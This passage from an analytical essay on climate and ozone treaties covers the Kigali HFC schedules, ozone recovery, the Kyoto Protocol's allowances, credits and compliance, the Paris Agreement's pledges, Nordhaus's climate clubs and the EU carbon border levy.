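| Developed countries | 2011–2013 | 90% from 2019 | 30% from 2029 | 15% from 2036 |
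| Developed, later start | 2011–2013 | 95% from 2020 | 30% from 2029 | 15% from 2036 |
| Developing countries | 2020–2022 | 100% from 2024 | 50% from 2040 | 20% from 2045 |
| Developing, later start | 2024–2026 | 100% from 2028 | 70% from 2042 | 15% from 2047 |

None of the HFC schedules goes to zero. Members can also agree on exemptions, including one for countries with very hot climates. Developing countries' baselines again come from years after the agreement, but without the old cap of 0.3 kilograms per person, so their governments had more reason to let HFC use grow before the limits began.

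Much of the rest of the amendment resembles the protocol's earlier rules. The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' extra costs, and governments license trade. Once the relevant paragraphs take effect, members will also have to ban trade in HFCs with states that have not accepted the limits. The rules for HFC-23 differ because they cover emissions directly. Governments have to report how much each factory emits and ensure that factories destroy as much as is practicable. By January 2026, 172 countries had ratified the amendment. The United States did so in 2022, with votes from more than 20 Republican senators.

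An earlier campaign by Micronesia and several allies shows how much the adjustment rule can matter. In 2007, they persuaded members within about six months to phase out HCFCs sooner. HCFCs were already on the list, so no country had to ratify the change. The HFC campaign took seven years to produce an amendment, which governments then had to ratify. It is easier to move a deadline for chemicals that everyone has agreed to abandon than to start restricting their replacements, and this must explain part of the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that members gained a good deal by allowing themselves to change existing limits by vote.

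During the campaign to control HFCs, researchers estimated that doing so could avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by the end of the century. The Montreal system therefore proved useful against a climate problem too, at least for gases that are made in chemical plants and have substitutes. Full compliance with the Kigali Amendment has not yet been tested, because developing countries do not have to cut below their baselines until 2029 at the earliest.

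### Recovery, and the world without a treaty

Members have phased out almost 99 percent of controlled ozone-depleting substances, according to The Week's *What healing of the ozone layer means for climate crisis*, which reports on the UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because the chemicals already in the air last for decades. Since about 2000, their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third relative to the level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

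The 2022 assessment projects that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level in about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates may change with the next full assessment, which the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* lists for the end of 2026.

Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) reports that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992. Weather affects the size of the hole, so the longer trend is better evidence than a single year. Paul Newman, who led NASA's ozone research for many years, told the Ozone Secretariat that the holes now form later, break up earlier and tend to be smaller than in previous decades.

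A gap in the rules is slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Governments excluded feedstock (ozone-depleting chemicals used to make other chemicals) from the limits, assuming that only about 0.5 percent of it would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that more is leaking. The factories leaking it may not be breaking any limit, so closing illegal plants will not solve the problem. Members would have to change the exclusion or require factories to control their leaks.

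Estimating what the treaty achieved requires a model of the world without it. At the time of the negotiations, the EPA projected that about half of the ozone layer would disappear by 2100 without controls, compared with 1.2 percent under the treaty. In 2020, the agency estimated that protecting the ozone layer would prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer in the United States alone.

The planet would also have warmed more. CFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and extra ultraviolet light damages plants, which then absorb less carbon dioxide. Paul Young and colleagues modelled both effects in *The Montreal Protocol Protects the Terrestrial Carbon Sink* (2021). They estimated that without the treaty the world would have been about 2.5°C warmer by 2100, on top of the warming from other emissions. The gases would have caused 1.7°C of this directly, and the damage to plants 0.85°C.

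These figures estimate the danger of uncontrolled CFC use better than they estimate the treaty's effect. A model in which CFC use keeps growing for a century leaves out what governments and consumers might have done without the treaty. American consumers had abandoned spray cans a decade before the protocol was signed, and many countries cut their emissions earlier and further than it required. But Sunstein adds that these countries may have done so partly because they expected the treaty and because the negotiations had taught them about the risks and the substitutes.

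## The Kyoto Protocol: binding targets without the largest emitters

Climate negotiators, like the ozone negotiators before them, started with a general convention and later added a protocol with numerical limits. In May 1992, governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in New York, and opened it for signature the next month at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. They promised to prevent dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions. In 1995 they agreed in Berlin to negotiate such limits for industrialized countries only, and in December 1997 they adopted the Kyoto Protocol.

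Kyoto exempted developing countries on the argument that rich countries had caused most of the problem so far. The same argument had won developing countries ten extra years under the Montreal Protocol, but Kyoto gave them no limits at all and no date for accepting any. Yet their emissions were growing fastest, and in 2007 Sunstein expected China to become the world's largest emitter soon.

### Allowances and credits

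The Kyoto Protocol (United Nations, 1997) covers carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and three kinds of industrial gas, and counts each by its warming effect. Industrialized countries as a group were to cut these emissions to at least 5 percent below 1990 levels, averaged over 2008–2012. The European Community accepted a cut of 8 percent, the United States 7 percent, and Japan and Canada 6 percent. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 levels, and Australia could emit 8 percent more than its 1990 level.

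Each country received an allowance for the five years as a whole:

**allowance = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5**

A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 92 percent could emit 460 million tonnes over the five-year period. A cold winter would not put it in breach, since it could make up the difference in another year.

Governments could also share or trade their allowances. The 15 countries then in the European Union pooled and redistributed theirs, so that Germany had to cut emissions by 21 percent while Portugal could increase them by 27 percent. Any country with a target could buy unused allowances from another. This moves emissions between countries without changing the total, and it saves money if the seller can cut emissions more cheaply.

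The Clean Development Mechanism extended this trade to developing countries, which had no allowances to sell. Suppose an Indian company builds a wind farm that cuts emissions from the country's power stations by 100,000 tonnes. The company earns 100,000 credits and sells them to a German firm, which can then emit 100,000 tonnes more. World emissions are the same as if the German firm had made the cut itself. But if the company would have built the wind farm anyway, the credits allow an extra 100,000 tonnes of emissions with no new cut to offset them.

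The treaty therefore required reductions to be "additional to any that would occur" without the project. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and the seller and buyer both gain if the auditor overestimates the reductions.

A related scheme, Joint Implementation, covered projects in countries that had targets. For each credit it issued, the host country gave up one of its own allowances, so a government that approved a worthless project would lose allowances without a matching fall in its emissions. This safeguard only worked on governments that were short of allowances. *Ex-Post Evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014) compares how two governments treated projects to cut nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants. France, which had few allowances to spare, measured the reductions strictly, while Ukraine, which had far more than it could use, chose the most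 generous method available.

### Japan's account

Japan met its target while emitting more than its allowance. Its target was 94 percent of its base-year emissions of 1,261 million tonnes. The table combines the official totals in UNFCCC's *Annual compilation and accounting report for Annex B Parties* (2015) with five times the forest and credit figures in Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *Japan's National Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Fiscal Year 2012 (Final Figures)*.

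| Japan, 2008–2012 | Million tonnes of CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|
| Allowance (1,261 × 0.94 × 5) | 5,928 |
| Actual emissions | 6,392 |
| Excess over the allowance | 464 |
| Carbon absorbed by forests and other land | about 244 |
| Excess after counting forests | about 220 |
| Units from abroad counted towards the target | about 372 |
| Left over | about 150 |

By the end of 2013, Japan held 150 million credits from the Clean Development Mechanism and 22 million from Joint Implementation, and had bought 226 million allowances from other governments. Many of the allowances came from the Czech Republic, Ukraine and Estonia, whose emissions had fallen with their economies after 1990. Under the contracts, these sellers had to spend the money on new emissions cuts at home.

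Japan's Ministry of the Environment reported an average reduction of 8.4 percent from the base year, more than the required 6 percent. Japan's actual emissions averaged 1.4 percent above the base year. They were highest in the last year, when power companies were burning more fossil fuel after the 2011 earthquake.

### The penalty for missing a target

As at Montreal, the negotiators postponed decisions on penalties. Unlike the Montreal text, the Kyoto Protocol required any procedure with binding consequences to be adopted as an amendment, which would bind only the governments that accepted it. Governments never adopted such an amendment. They approved the compliance rules by an ordinary decision (UNFCCC, 2005). That decision set up a committee with one branch to help struggling countries and another to enforce the targets.

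Under those rules, a country that exceeded its allowance would have its allowance for the next period cut by 1.3 tonnes for every tonne of excess. It would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and could not sell allowances in the meantime.

The original Kyoto Protocol set no targets for the years after 2012. New ones needed an amendment, and no government could be given a target without its written consent. A government that owed 130 million tonnes could ask for its allowance to be raised by the same amount before it agreed to a new target, or it could refuse a target altogether. Once the treaty had been in effect for a country for three years, its government could also withdraw without penalty by giving one year's notice.

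The Kyoto Protocol also had no equivalent of Montreal's trade restrictions, so a government that never joined lost nothing by it.

Exclusion from the carbon market had more effect, but only on countries with allowances to sell. Reviewers found in 2010 that Ukraine's emissions accounts were incomplete, and in late 2011 the enforcement branch suspended Ukraine from trading. It lifted the suspension in March 2012 after Ukraine dealt with the problems. Bulgaria, Romania and Lithuania lost and regained the right to trade in the same way. All four had spare allowances, so suspension kept them from income they could have earned.

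### The American refusal and the Canadian exit

In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference met, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set limits for rich countries without setting them for developing countries in the same period. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to ratify it.

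George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in a letter to four senators on 13 March 2001. He cited the Senate's vote as proof of a consensus that the protocol was "an unfair and ineffective means" of dealing with climate change. He also expected it to cause serious economic harm, and influential estimates at the time projected a net loss for the United States if it joined.

The American refusal nearly prevented the treaty from taking effect. It required ratification by 55 countries, including industrialized countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 percent and Russia for about 17 percent, so the others could reach only 47 percent without them. This gave Russia a veto and bargaining power. Russia ratified in 2004, and Morel and Shishlov note the view that it did so in exchange for European support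 for its entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect in February 2005.

The threshold allowed the treaty to take effect without the largest emitter. If the negotiators had required two-thirds of the group's emissions, the remaining countries would have fallen just short, and the treaty could not have taken effect until the United States joined. That might have pushed the others to find terms the Senate could accept, or it might equally have left them with no treaty in force.

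Canada ratified the protocol but left before the final accounting. By the end of the period its emissions had exceeded its allowance by about 728 million tonnes, and it had bought hardly any credits. In December 2011 the government gave notice of withdrawal, which took effect a year later, about two weeks before the period ended. It argued that staying would have meant sending $14 billion abroad, which works out at about $19 a tonne.

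Morel and Shishlov calculate that by 2014 credits cost around $0.10 a tonne, so Canada could have covered its shortfall for $70–80 million. Prices were higher when the government decided to withdraw, and Canadian purchases would have pushed them up somewhat. Even so, Canada could probably have complied at a small fraction of the cost it had claimed, although withdrawing cost nothing.

### Why almost everyone complied

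In 2007, before the target period began, Sunstein thought many countries would probably miss their targets. Emissions were rising in many of the wealthy countries that had accepted targets, and he saw little reason for them to bear the cost of reversing the increase.

In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) examined the final accounts of the 36 countries that took part for the whole period and found that all of them complied. Only nine, including Japan, Spain and Switzerland, exceeded their limits and needed emissions units from abroad to comply. Their combined excess was about 1 percent of the average annual emissions that Kyoto capped.

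The official accounts show where the slack was. All figures are in millions of tonnes for the five years, before counting forests and credits.

| Party | Allowance | Emissions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 16,617 | 11,188 | −5,430 |
| Ukraine | 4,604 | 1,999 | −2,605 |
| European Union (15 members) | 19,621 | 18,822 | −799 |
| Australia | 2,958 | 2,711 | −246 |
| Japan | 5,928 | 6,392 | +464 |
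| All parties with targets | 57,642 | 46,723 | −10,919 |

Russia and Ukraine account for nearly three-quarters of the total surplus of emission allowances. Their allowances were based on the Soviet economy of 1990, but much of their heavy industry had closed by the time governments met in Kyoto. Critics called the surplus "hot air" because selling it would let buyers emit more without requiring any new cut from the sellers. The negotiators knew about the surplus in 1997 and expected the United States to buy much of it. When the United States stayed out, there were far more allowances than anyone needed.

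The participants emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their targets allowed. Shishlov and colleagues estimate the hot air at 2.2 billion tonnes a year, which is most of that margin. But hot air does not explain all of the compliance. If Russia, Ukraine and the other former communist countries had started from their 1997 emissions, the group's target would have been a cut of 22.5 percent rather than 4 percent. In their earlier report, Morel and Shishlov calculated that the participants would have missed even this tougher target by only 32 million tonnes a year, and that the carbon absorbed by their forests would have covered the gap.

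If the United States and Canada had also been in the treaty and there had been no hot air, the group would have been short by about 1.2 billion tonnes a year, more than the Clean Development Mechanism could have supplied. The targets would then have required countries to make real changes.

Luck and generous rules also helped countries meet their targets. The financial crisis reduced developed countries' emissions by 1.5 billion tonnes a year between 2007 and 2009. Australia benefited from a clause that let countries add emissions from clearing forests to their 1990 baseline if their land had been a net source of emissions that year. The clause added 132 million tonnes to a baseline that would otherwise have been 416 million, even though Australian land clearing had already fallen sharply by the time the treaty was signed. Without the clause, an 8 percent increase would have allowed Australia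 about 2,250 million tonnes over the five years, and its emissions would have exceeded that limit by 21 percent.

Sunstein was therefore wrong about compliance, but the treaty deserves little credit for it. Most participants had targets they could meet cheaply, and the price of credits collapsed. The United States, which would have had the largest shortfall, never joined, and Canada left before the final accounting. Compliance was perfect partly because governments that expected to miss their targets could stay out or leave.

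### Credits for a waste gas

The earliest and largest projects under the Clean Development Mechanism destroyed waste gases from chemical plants. By January 2014 the scheme had registered 7,418 projects and issued 1.4 billion credits, about 55 percent of them for destroying HFC-23 and nitrous oxide. The ten largest projects, all of this kind, earned 45 percent of all credits. Projects in African countries earned less than 2 percent.

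HFC-23 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, which the Montreal Protocol was phasing out. Kyoto's accounts treated one tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a factory produces 3 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant, it would earn 351 credits for burning the 0.03 tonnes of waste gas that come with each tonne of refrigerant. At €10 a credit, that is about €3,500, more than the refrigerant would sell for, and burning the gas costs very little. The owner would therefore have a reason to make more refrigerant than customers want, or to run the plant so that it produces more waste gas.

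The scheme's board saw the danger, so it limited credits to older factories and capped how much waste gas each could claim for. Russia's Joint Implementation projects lacked effective limits of this kind. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, found that plants destroying HFC-23 and SF6 generated more waste gas than ever before once they could earn credits for destroying the extra amount. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its own carbon market in 2013.

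Kyoto's market paid the going price for a credit, however little the emissions cut had cost. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays only the agreed extra cost of a project, so it would have paid a factory owner the cost of buying and running an incinerator. That approach leaves much less profit in producing waste, but someone has to check each factory's costs.

### What happened to emissions

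Emissions in the participating countries fell by 24 percent from the base year, counting forests, but most of that drop came from the collapse of communist industry before 1997. World emissions grew by 37 percent between 1990 and 2010, according to Morel and Shishlov. The 36 participants produced only 24 percent of the world total in 2010, so even a much larger cut could not have stopped the rise. The targets did not cover international flights and shipping, and the participants' emissions from these sources grew by 52 percent between 1990 and 2012.

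To measure the treaty's effect, researchers have to estimate what the participants would have emitted without it. Nada Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, made this estimate from countries that had no targets, giving more weight to those whose earlier emissions had followed a similar path. She found that the participants emitted about 7 percent less than they otherwise would have. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, used a related method on one major emitter at a time and found very little evidence of any reduction. Both results could be right, because an effect of a few percent is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in a single country's emissions. If Maamoun's figure holds for all the participants, Kyoto reduced world emissions by less than 2 percent.

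Leakage could make the true effect even smaller. If a steelmaker in Germany closes because of carbon costs and its customers buy steel from China, German emissions fall but the world's may not. Researchers look for this by counting emissions where people use goods instead of where factories make them. Counted this way, carbon dioxide emissions in the participating countries outside the former communist bloc rose by 5.9 percent between 1990 and 2011.

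Companies were moving production to Asia for many reasons unrelated to Kyoto, so a rise in imported emissions does not show that the treaty caused it. Morel and Shishlov point out that industrial output in these same countries grew by 2.9 percent between 1990 and 2010, while industry's direct emissions fell by 20.6 percent. The fall therefore cannot simply reflect a loss of production. It came from lower emissions per unit of output, though a shift from steel to lighter goods could have the same effect. Emissions per unit of output also fell by 21.4 percent in the United States and Canada, almost as much as the 22.8 percent among the western participants. This crude comparison suggests that industry would have become cleaner even without the treaty.

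In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr tried to isolate the treaty's effect on trade by comparing changes in 40 countries, some with Kyoto targets and some without. Governments may have accepted targets because they already expected their emissions to fall, so Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on Kyoto commitments. Governments that join one such treaty tend to join others, but joining the court has no obvious effect on a country's emissions.

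"Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations" (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) found that a Kyoto commitment reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 percent but did not reduce the emissions from its consumption. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. If these figures are right, the treaty moved emissions abroad without reducing the global total.

That conclusion needs some caution because the data end in 2007, before the targets applied, so the study measures how countries behaved while preparing for them. Members of the court also differ from non-members in other ways that affect trade, since many are European countries whose economies were integrating at the time. But the study addresses the right question, and Maamoun's 7 percent estimate does not contradict it, because she counted only emissions within each country's borders. Kyoto probably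 lowered domestic emissions modestly, but imports offset an unknown share of the reduction, possibly all of it.

### The second period, and the accounts

A 2009 conference in Copenhagen was supposed to produce a replacement for the Kyoto Protocol. When it failed, governments agreed to extend the protocol from 2013 to 2020. The European Union, Australia and a few others accepted new targets. Russia, Japan and New Zealand declined, and the treaty gave the other countries no way to object. As a result, the countries with targets produced only about 15 percent of the world's emissions.

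Kyoto's rules also let countries carry unused allowances into the period covered by the new targets. Carbon Market Watch's *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* (2013) describes how governments tried to limit this at a meeting in Doha in 2012. Up to 7 billion allowances could still be carried over, enough to cover about three-quarters of what all the participants emitted in a year.

In the decision that set the new targets, UNFCCC's *Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol pursuant to its Article 3, paragraph 9* (2013), governments recognized an "urgent need" to ratify the amendment. It required acceptance by three-quarters of the protocol's members and took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

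Kyoto's defenders emphasize the institutions it left behind. Every country with a target had to build a national system for estimating its emissions and submit the results to outside reviewers. Morel and Shishlov consider this monitoring essential to trust between governments, and think the long negotiations over legally binding targets were a poor use of time by comparison. They argue that the targets were binding largely in theory, and Canada's withdrawal seems to support this.

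The carbon markets left a more mixed legacy. The European Union launched its emissions trading system in 2005, partly to meet its Kyoto target, and European companies then became the main buyers of Kyoto credits. They bought more than a billion, although the 15 older member states would have met their joint target without them. European law created this demand, and companies could not withdraw from it as Canada had withdrawn from Kyoto.

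## The Paris Agreement: voluntary targets, and attempts to add trade penalties

Kyoto had shown that a government could refuse a binding target or abandon one. Under the Paris Agreement of December 2015, each government sets its own target and reports on it, with no penalty for missing it. Political scientists call this design pledge and review. Almost every country joined, including China and India, which had no limits under Kyoto, and for a time the United States.

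### What members have to do

The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* sets a shared goal of keeping warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels while trying to limit it to 1.5°C, but it does not assign each country a share of the emissions cuts. Each member must submit a pledge, formally a "nationally determined contribution", and pursue domestic measures "with the aim of" achieving it. A government that submits a weak pledge, or tries to meet a strong one and fails, has not broken the treaty.

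Under the Paris Agreement, rich countries "should" adopt targets that cover their whole economies. A late draft had "shall", but American negotiators insisted on "should" because a binding target would probably have required the consent of the Senate, which had voted 95–0 against a treaty like Kyoto.

Members submit a new pledge every five years, and each is supposed to go further than the last. Governments also assess their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", first held in 2023. Publicity is meant to push laggards to do more, but governments face no penalty even for missing the deadline to submit a pledge. Only 60 of the 193 members had set targets for 2035 by September 2025 (Anderson, 2025, *World on Track for 2.8°C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable*).

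The reporting rules are firmer. Every member must provide an inventory of its emissions and enough information to track its pledge, and outside experts review both. But the review and the work of the expert committee that oversees compliance must both be "non-punitive". Kyoto's enforcement branch could at least suspend a country from carbon trading.

Paris also allows countries to trade emissions reductions, with one improvement on Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism. A country that sells a reduction cannot count it towards its own pledge if another country uses it. As under Joint Implementation, a government that approves worthless projects therefore makes its own target harder to meet. The safeguard also has the same weakness, because a government with a very easy target can sell reductions and still meet it.

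A member can leave on a year's notice once the treaty has applied to it for three years.

### Two American withdrawals

Donald Trump announced the first US withdrawal in 2017, but the three-year rule delayed it until 4 November 2020. Joe Biden brought the country back in on 19 February 2021, after three and a half months outside the agreement. He promised to cut emissions from 2005 levels by at least half by 2030, and later by 61 to 66 percent by 2035. Trump began a second withdrawal when he returned to office in January 2025. Harvard's environmental and energy law programme gives 27 January 2026 as the date it took effect.

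On 7 January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would also leave the UNFCCC, the 1992 convention under which both Kyoto and Paris were agreed. It would be the first country to do so, according to *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty* (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, 2026). The US government gave formal notice on 27 February 2026, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later (United Nations, 2026).

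Leaving the convention may be harder to reverse than leaving Paris. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) explains that Barack Obama and Biden joined Paris without a new Senate vote by relying on the Senate's unanimous approval of the convention in 1992. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) points out that only members of the convention can join Paris, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree on whether the 1992 vote would still be enough to rejoin. It is also unclear whether a president must ask Congress before leaving a treaty the Senate has approved.

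When the United States first left the Paris Agreement, no other government followed. This is some evidence that voluntary membership is more stable than it looks, though governments also have little reason to leave a treaty that requires so little of them.

### Pledges and policies, in degrees

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' pledges and policies with the cuts needed to meet the Paris goals. The October 2026 edition, whose summary appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), estimates that the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

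When governments adopted the agreement, projected warming was 3 to 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. The table shows UNEP's three most recent estimates for this century. The first two rows come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) and the last from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

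| UNEP report | Warming under current policies | Warming if governments meet their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Small year-to-year changes in projected warming mean little. New methods accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025, and the worse outlook in 2026 reflects both the American withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions. If governments also met their net-zero targets, warming would reach about 2.1°C, compared with 2.2°C in the equivalent projection five years earlier (The Brussels Times, *‘Overshoot is not surrender’*, 2026).

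The gap between policies and pledges shrank in 2026, mostly because UNEP changed its accounting. It now uses current US policies in place of the US pledge, so the gap no longer includes the country's failure to meet that pledge.

If carried out in full, the current pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035. Staying below 2°C would take a cut of about 24 percent, and UNEP's most ambitious remaining route to 1.5°C would take 45 percent. Even on that route, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century, and returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would mean removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. UNEP considers it uncertain whether removal on that scale is possible.

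### The treaty or cheap solar power?

UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering warming projections and spurring renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). But the falling cost of clean energy is a competing explanation, and much of that fall came before the treaty. Solar panel prices dropped by roughly 80 percent between 2009 and 2015, as Germany subsidized demand and Chinese manufacturers built huge factories.

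Solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Each doubling of total production has tended to cut the price by about 20 percent, so ten doublings would reduce it to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of its starting level. A household that buys panels to save money therefore makes them slightly cheaper for everyone else. Many small private choices like this add up to a public benefit, the reverse of a diffuse harm. Battery packs have also become about 90 percent cheaper since 2010, which makes it easier to store solar power and sell electric cars.

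Lower costs change the incentives that make climate treaties difficult. In the example of a hundred states, restraint cost a state 10 units and brought it a benefit of 1. If technology reduced the cost below 1, every state would act without a treaty. Solar and wind power are already below that threshold in many places. Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026) reports that Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, responded to the 2026 report by saying that renewables are now the cheapest source of new electricity in most of the world, and that solar power had grown seven times faster than expected a decade ago.

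Researchers can't easily isolate the Paris Agreement's effect. They estimated Kyoto's effect by comparing countries that had targets with countries that did not, but nearly every country joined Paris, so there is almost no comparison group. The United States has left and rejoined, but each change came with a new president who also changed domestic energy policy.

The treaty may have helped indirectly. Governments that expected others to cut emissions had more reason to support clean industries, and investors may have taken the shared goal as a sign of future demand. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, and governments might not have adopted some of them without Paris. But the results most closely tied to the treaty are the pledges made every five years, and UNEP found in 2025 that the new ones had "barely moved the needle". Those submitted during the following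 year made a negligible difference. The treaty probably deserves some credit for the lower projections, but less than cheap technology and the national policies that helped make it cheap.

Cheap solar power does not by itself close coal plants that are already paid for, and it has so far done little to cut emissions from steel, cement or ship fuel. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose by between 0.4 and 1.1 percent in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that US emissions increased by 133 million tonnes, far more than any other country's, as electricity demand grew and coal power recovered. Where polluting is still cheaper, governments have looked to trade measures for the pressure that the Paris Agreement lacks.

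### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed the best-known version in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would agree on a minimum carbon price, which each could impose through a tax or a trading system. They would also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions had a similar purpose but covered only the controlled chemicals and related products.

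Nordhaus preferred a tariff on all goods to a charge on the carbon dioxide emitted in making them. Most emissions come from activities such as driving and generating electricity for local use, so a charge on traded carbon misses them. If a country sells the club $200 billion of goods a year, and making them releases 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, a charge of $25 a tonne would collect $2.5 billion, while a 3 percent tariff would collect $6 billion. The tariff is also easier to calculate, because customs officers already know what the goods are worth. At low rates, it can benefit the countries that impose it, because foreign sellers absorb part of the cost. Members therefore have a reason to carry out their threat to impose the tariff, which is not true of most sanctions.

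He tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, each of which joined only if it would be better off inside. He tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no substantial club formed. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent was enough to bring in most or all of the regions. Higher carbon prices required higher tariffs, and at $100 even a 10 percent tariff left participation well short of complete.

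The club weakens at high carbon prices because the cost of membership rises faster than the price. If a country's emissions cuts grow in proportion to the carbon price, doubling the price doubles both the tonnes cut and the average cost per tonne, so the total cost quadruples. The penalty for staying out grows only if members also raise the tariff.

Nordhaus's central estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was about $25, but in 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated it at $190. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, the clubs that hold together most easily in his model are much too weak. The model also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus recognized that existing trade law was an obstacle and proposed amending it to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation.

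Nobody has built such a club. The G7 countries founded a Climate Club in 2022, but it is a forum for cooperation on industry and has no tariff.

### Europe's carbon border levy

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is the closest thing to a large-scale trial of trade penalties. Its main purpose is to prevent leakage, the shift of production to countries with weaker climate rules. European steelmakers pay for their emissions through the EU's emissions trading system, launched in 2005, and without a matching charge on imports they could lose business to foreign mills that pay nothing. The EU had protected them by giving them free allowances, but this also weakened their incentive to pollute less.

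The levy covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers had to start reporting emissions in October 2023, and imports have incurred charges since 1 January 2026. Under changes the EU adopted in 2025, importers begin buying certificates for those emissions in February 2027. Most small importers are exempt because the levy generally doesn't apply to anyone bringing in less than 50 tonnes a year.

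The charge grows as Europe withdraws free allowances from its own producers. Suppose making a tonne of imported steel released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a European mill would originally have received free allowances for 1.4 tonnes, and the carbon price is €80 a tonne. In 2026 European producers keep 97.5 percent of their free allowances, so the importer can deduct 1.365 tonnes and pays for the remaining 0.635, or about €51. From 2034, when the free allowances end, the importer would pay for both tonnes, or €160.

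An importer can also deduct any carbon price already paid where the goods were made, which gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves. If the exporting country in this example taxed carbon at €40 a tonne, its government would collect €80 of the €160 that would otherwise go to Europe. But the incentive applies only to exports in the covered industries. The charge on a country's steel doesn't depend on whether the country stays in the Paris Agreement or how much coal it burns for domestic electricity. Companies can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which lowers the levy but leaves global emissions the same.

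Other governments have both copied the EU and objected to it. Britain announced its own border levy for 2027. In 2025, Turkey passed a law for an emissions trading system, and China extended its system to steel, cement and aluminium. The levy probably encouraged these steps, though China had planned its expansion for years. India called the levy unfair, and Russia brought a complaint at the World Trade Organization. In August 2025, the EU promised the United States that it would seek more flexibility in applying the rules.

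The legal dispute is about discrimination. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid a member to treat one country's goods worse than another's, or to treat foreign goods worse than its own. Critics argue that the levy does this by charging different amounts for identical steel depending on how a foreign factory made it. The EU replies that domestic and foreign producers face the same carbon price, and that trade law makes exceptions for conservation. In a dispute over shrimp fishing that harmed sea turtles, the organization's judges accepted that a country could restrict imports because of how foreign fishers caught the shrimp, as long as it applied the rule even-handedly. The levy therefore has a reasonable defence, but Nordhaus's tariff would be much harder to defend because it would apply to goods that have nothing to do with carbon.

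The complaint about fairness is stronger. Poor countries did little to cause climate change, and a few depend heavily on the affected industries. Mozambique, for example, has sold much of its aluminium to Europe. The Paris Agreement requires members to consider the concerns of countries whose economies suffer from climate measures, especially developing ones. The levy's defenders answer that exempting poor countries would encourage companies to move dirty production there, and that clean producers pay little. Those are good reasons to charge exporters from every country, but they do not justify Europe keeping the revenue. Europe could return it to poor exporting countries to pay for cleaner factories, much as the Multilateral Fund paid for replacing CFCs, but the levy's rules do not reserve the money for them.

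### The shipping price and American retaliation

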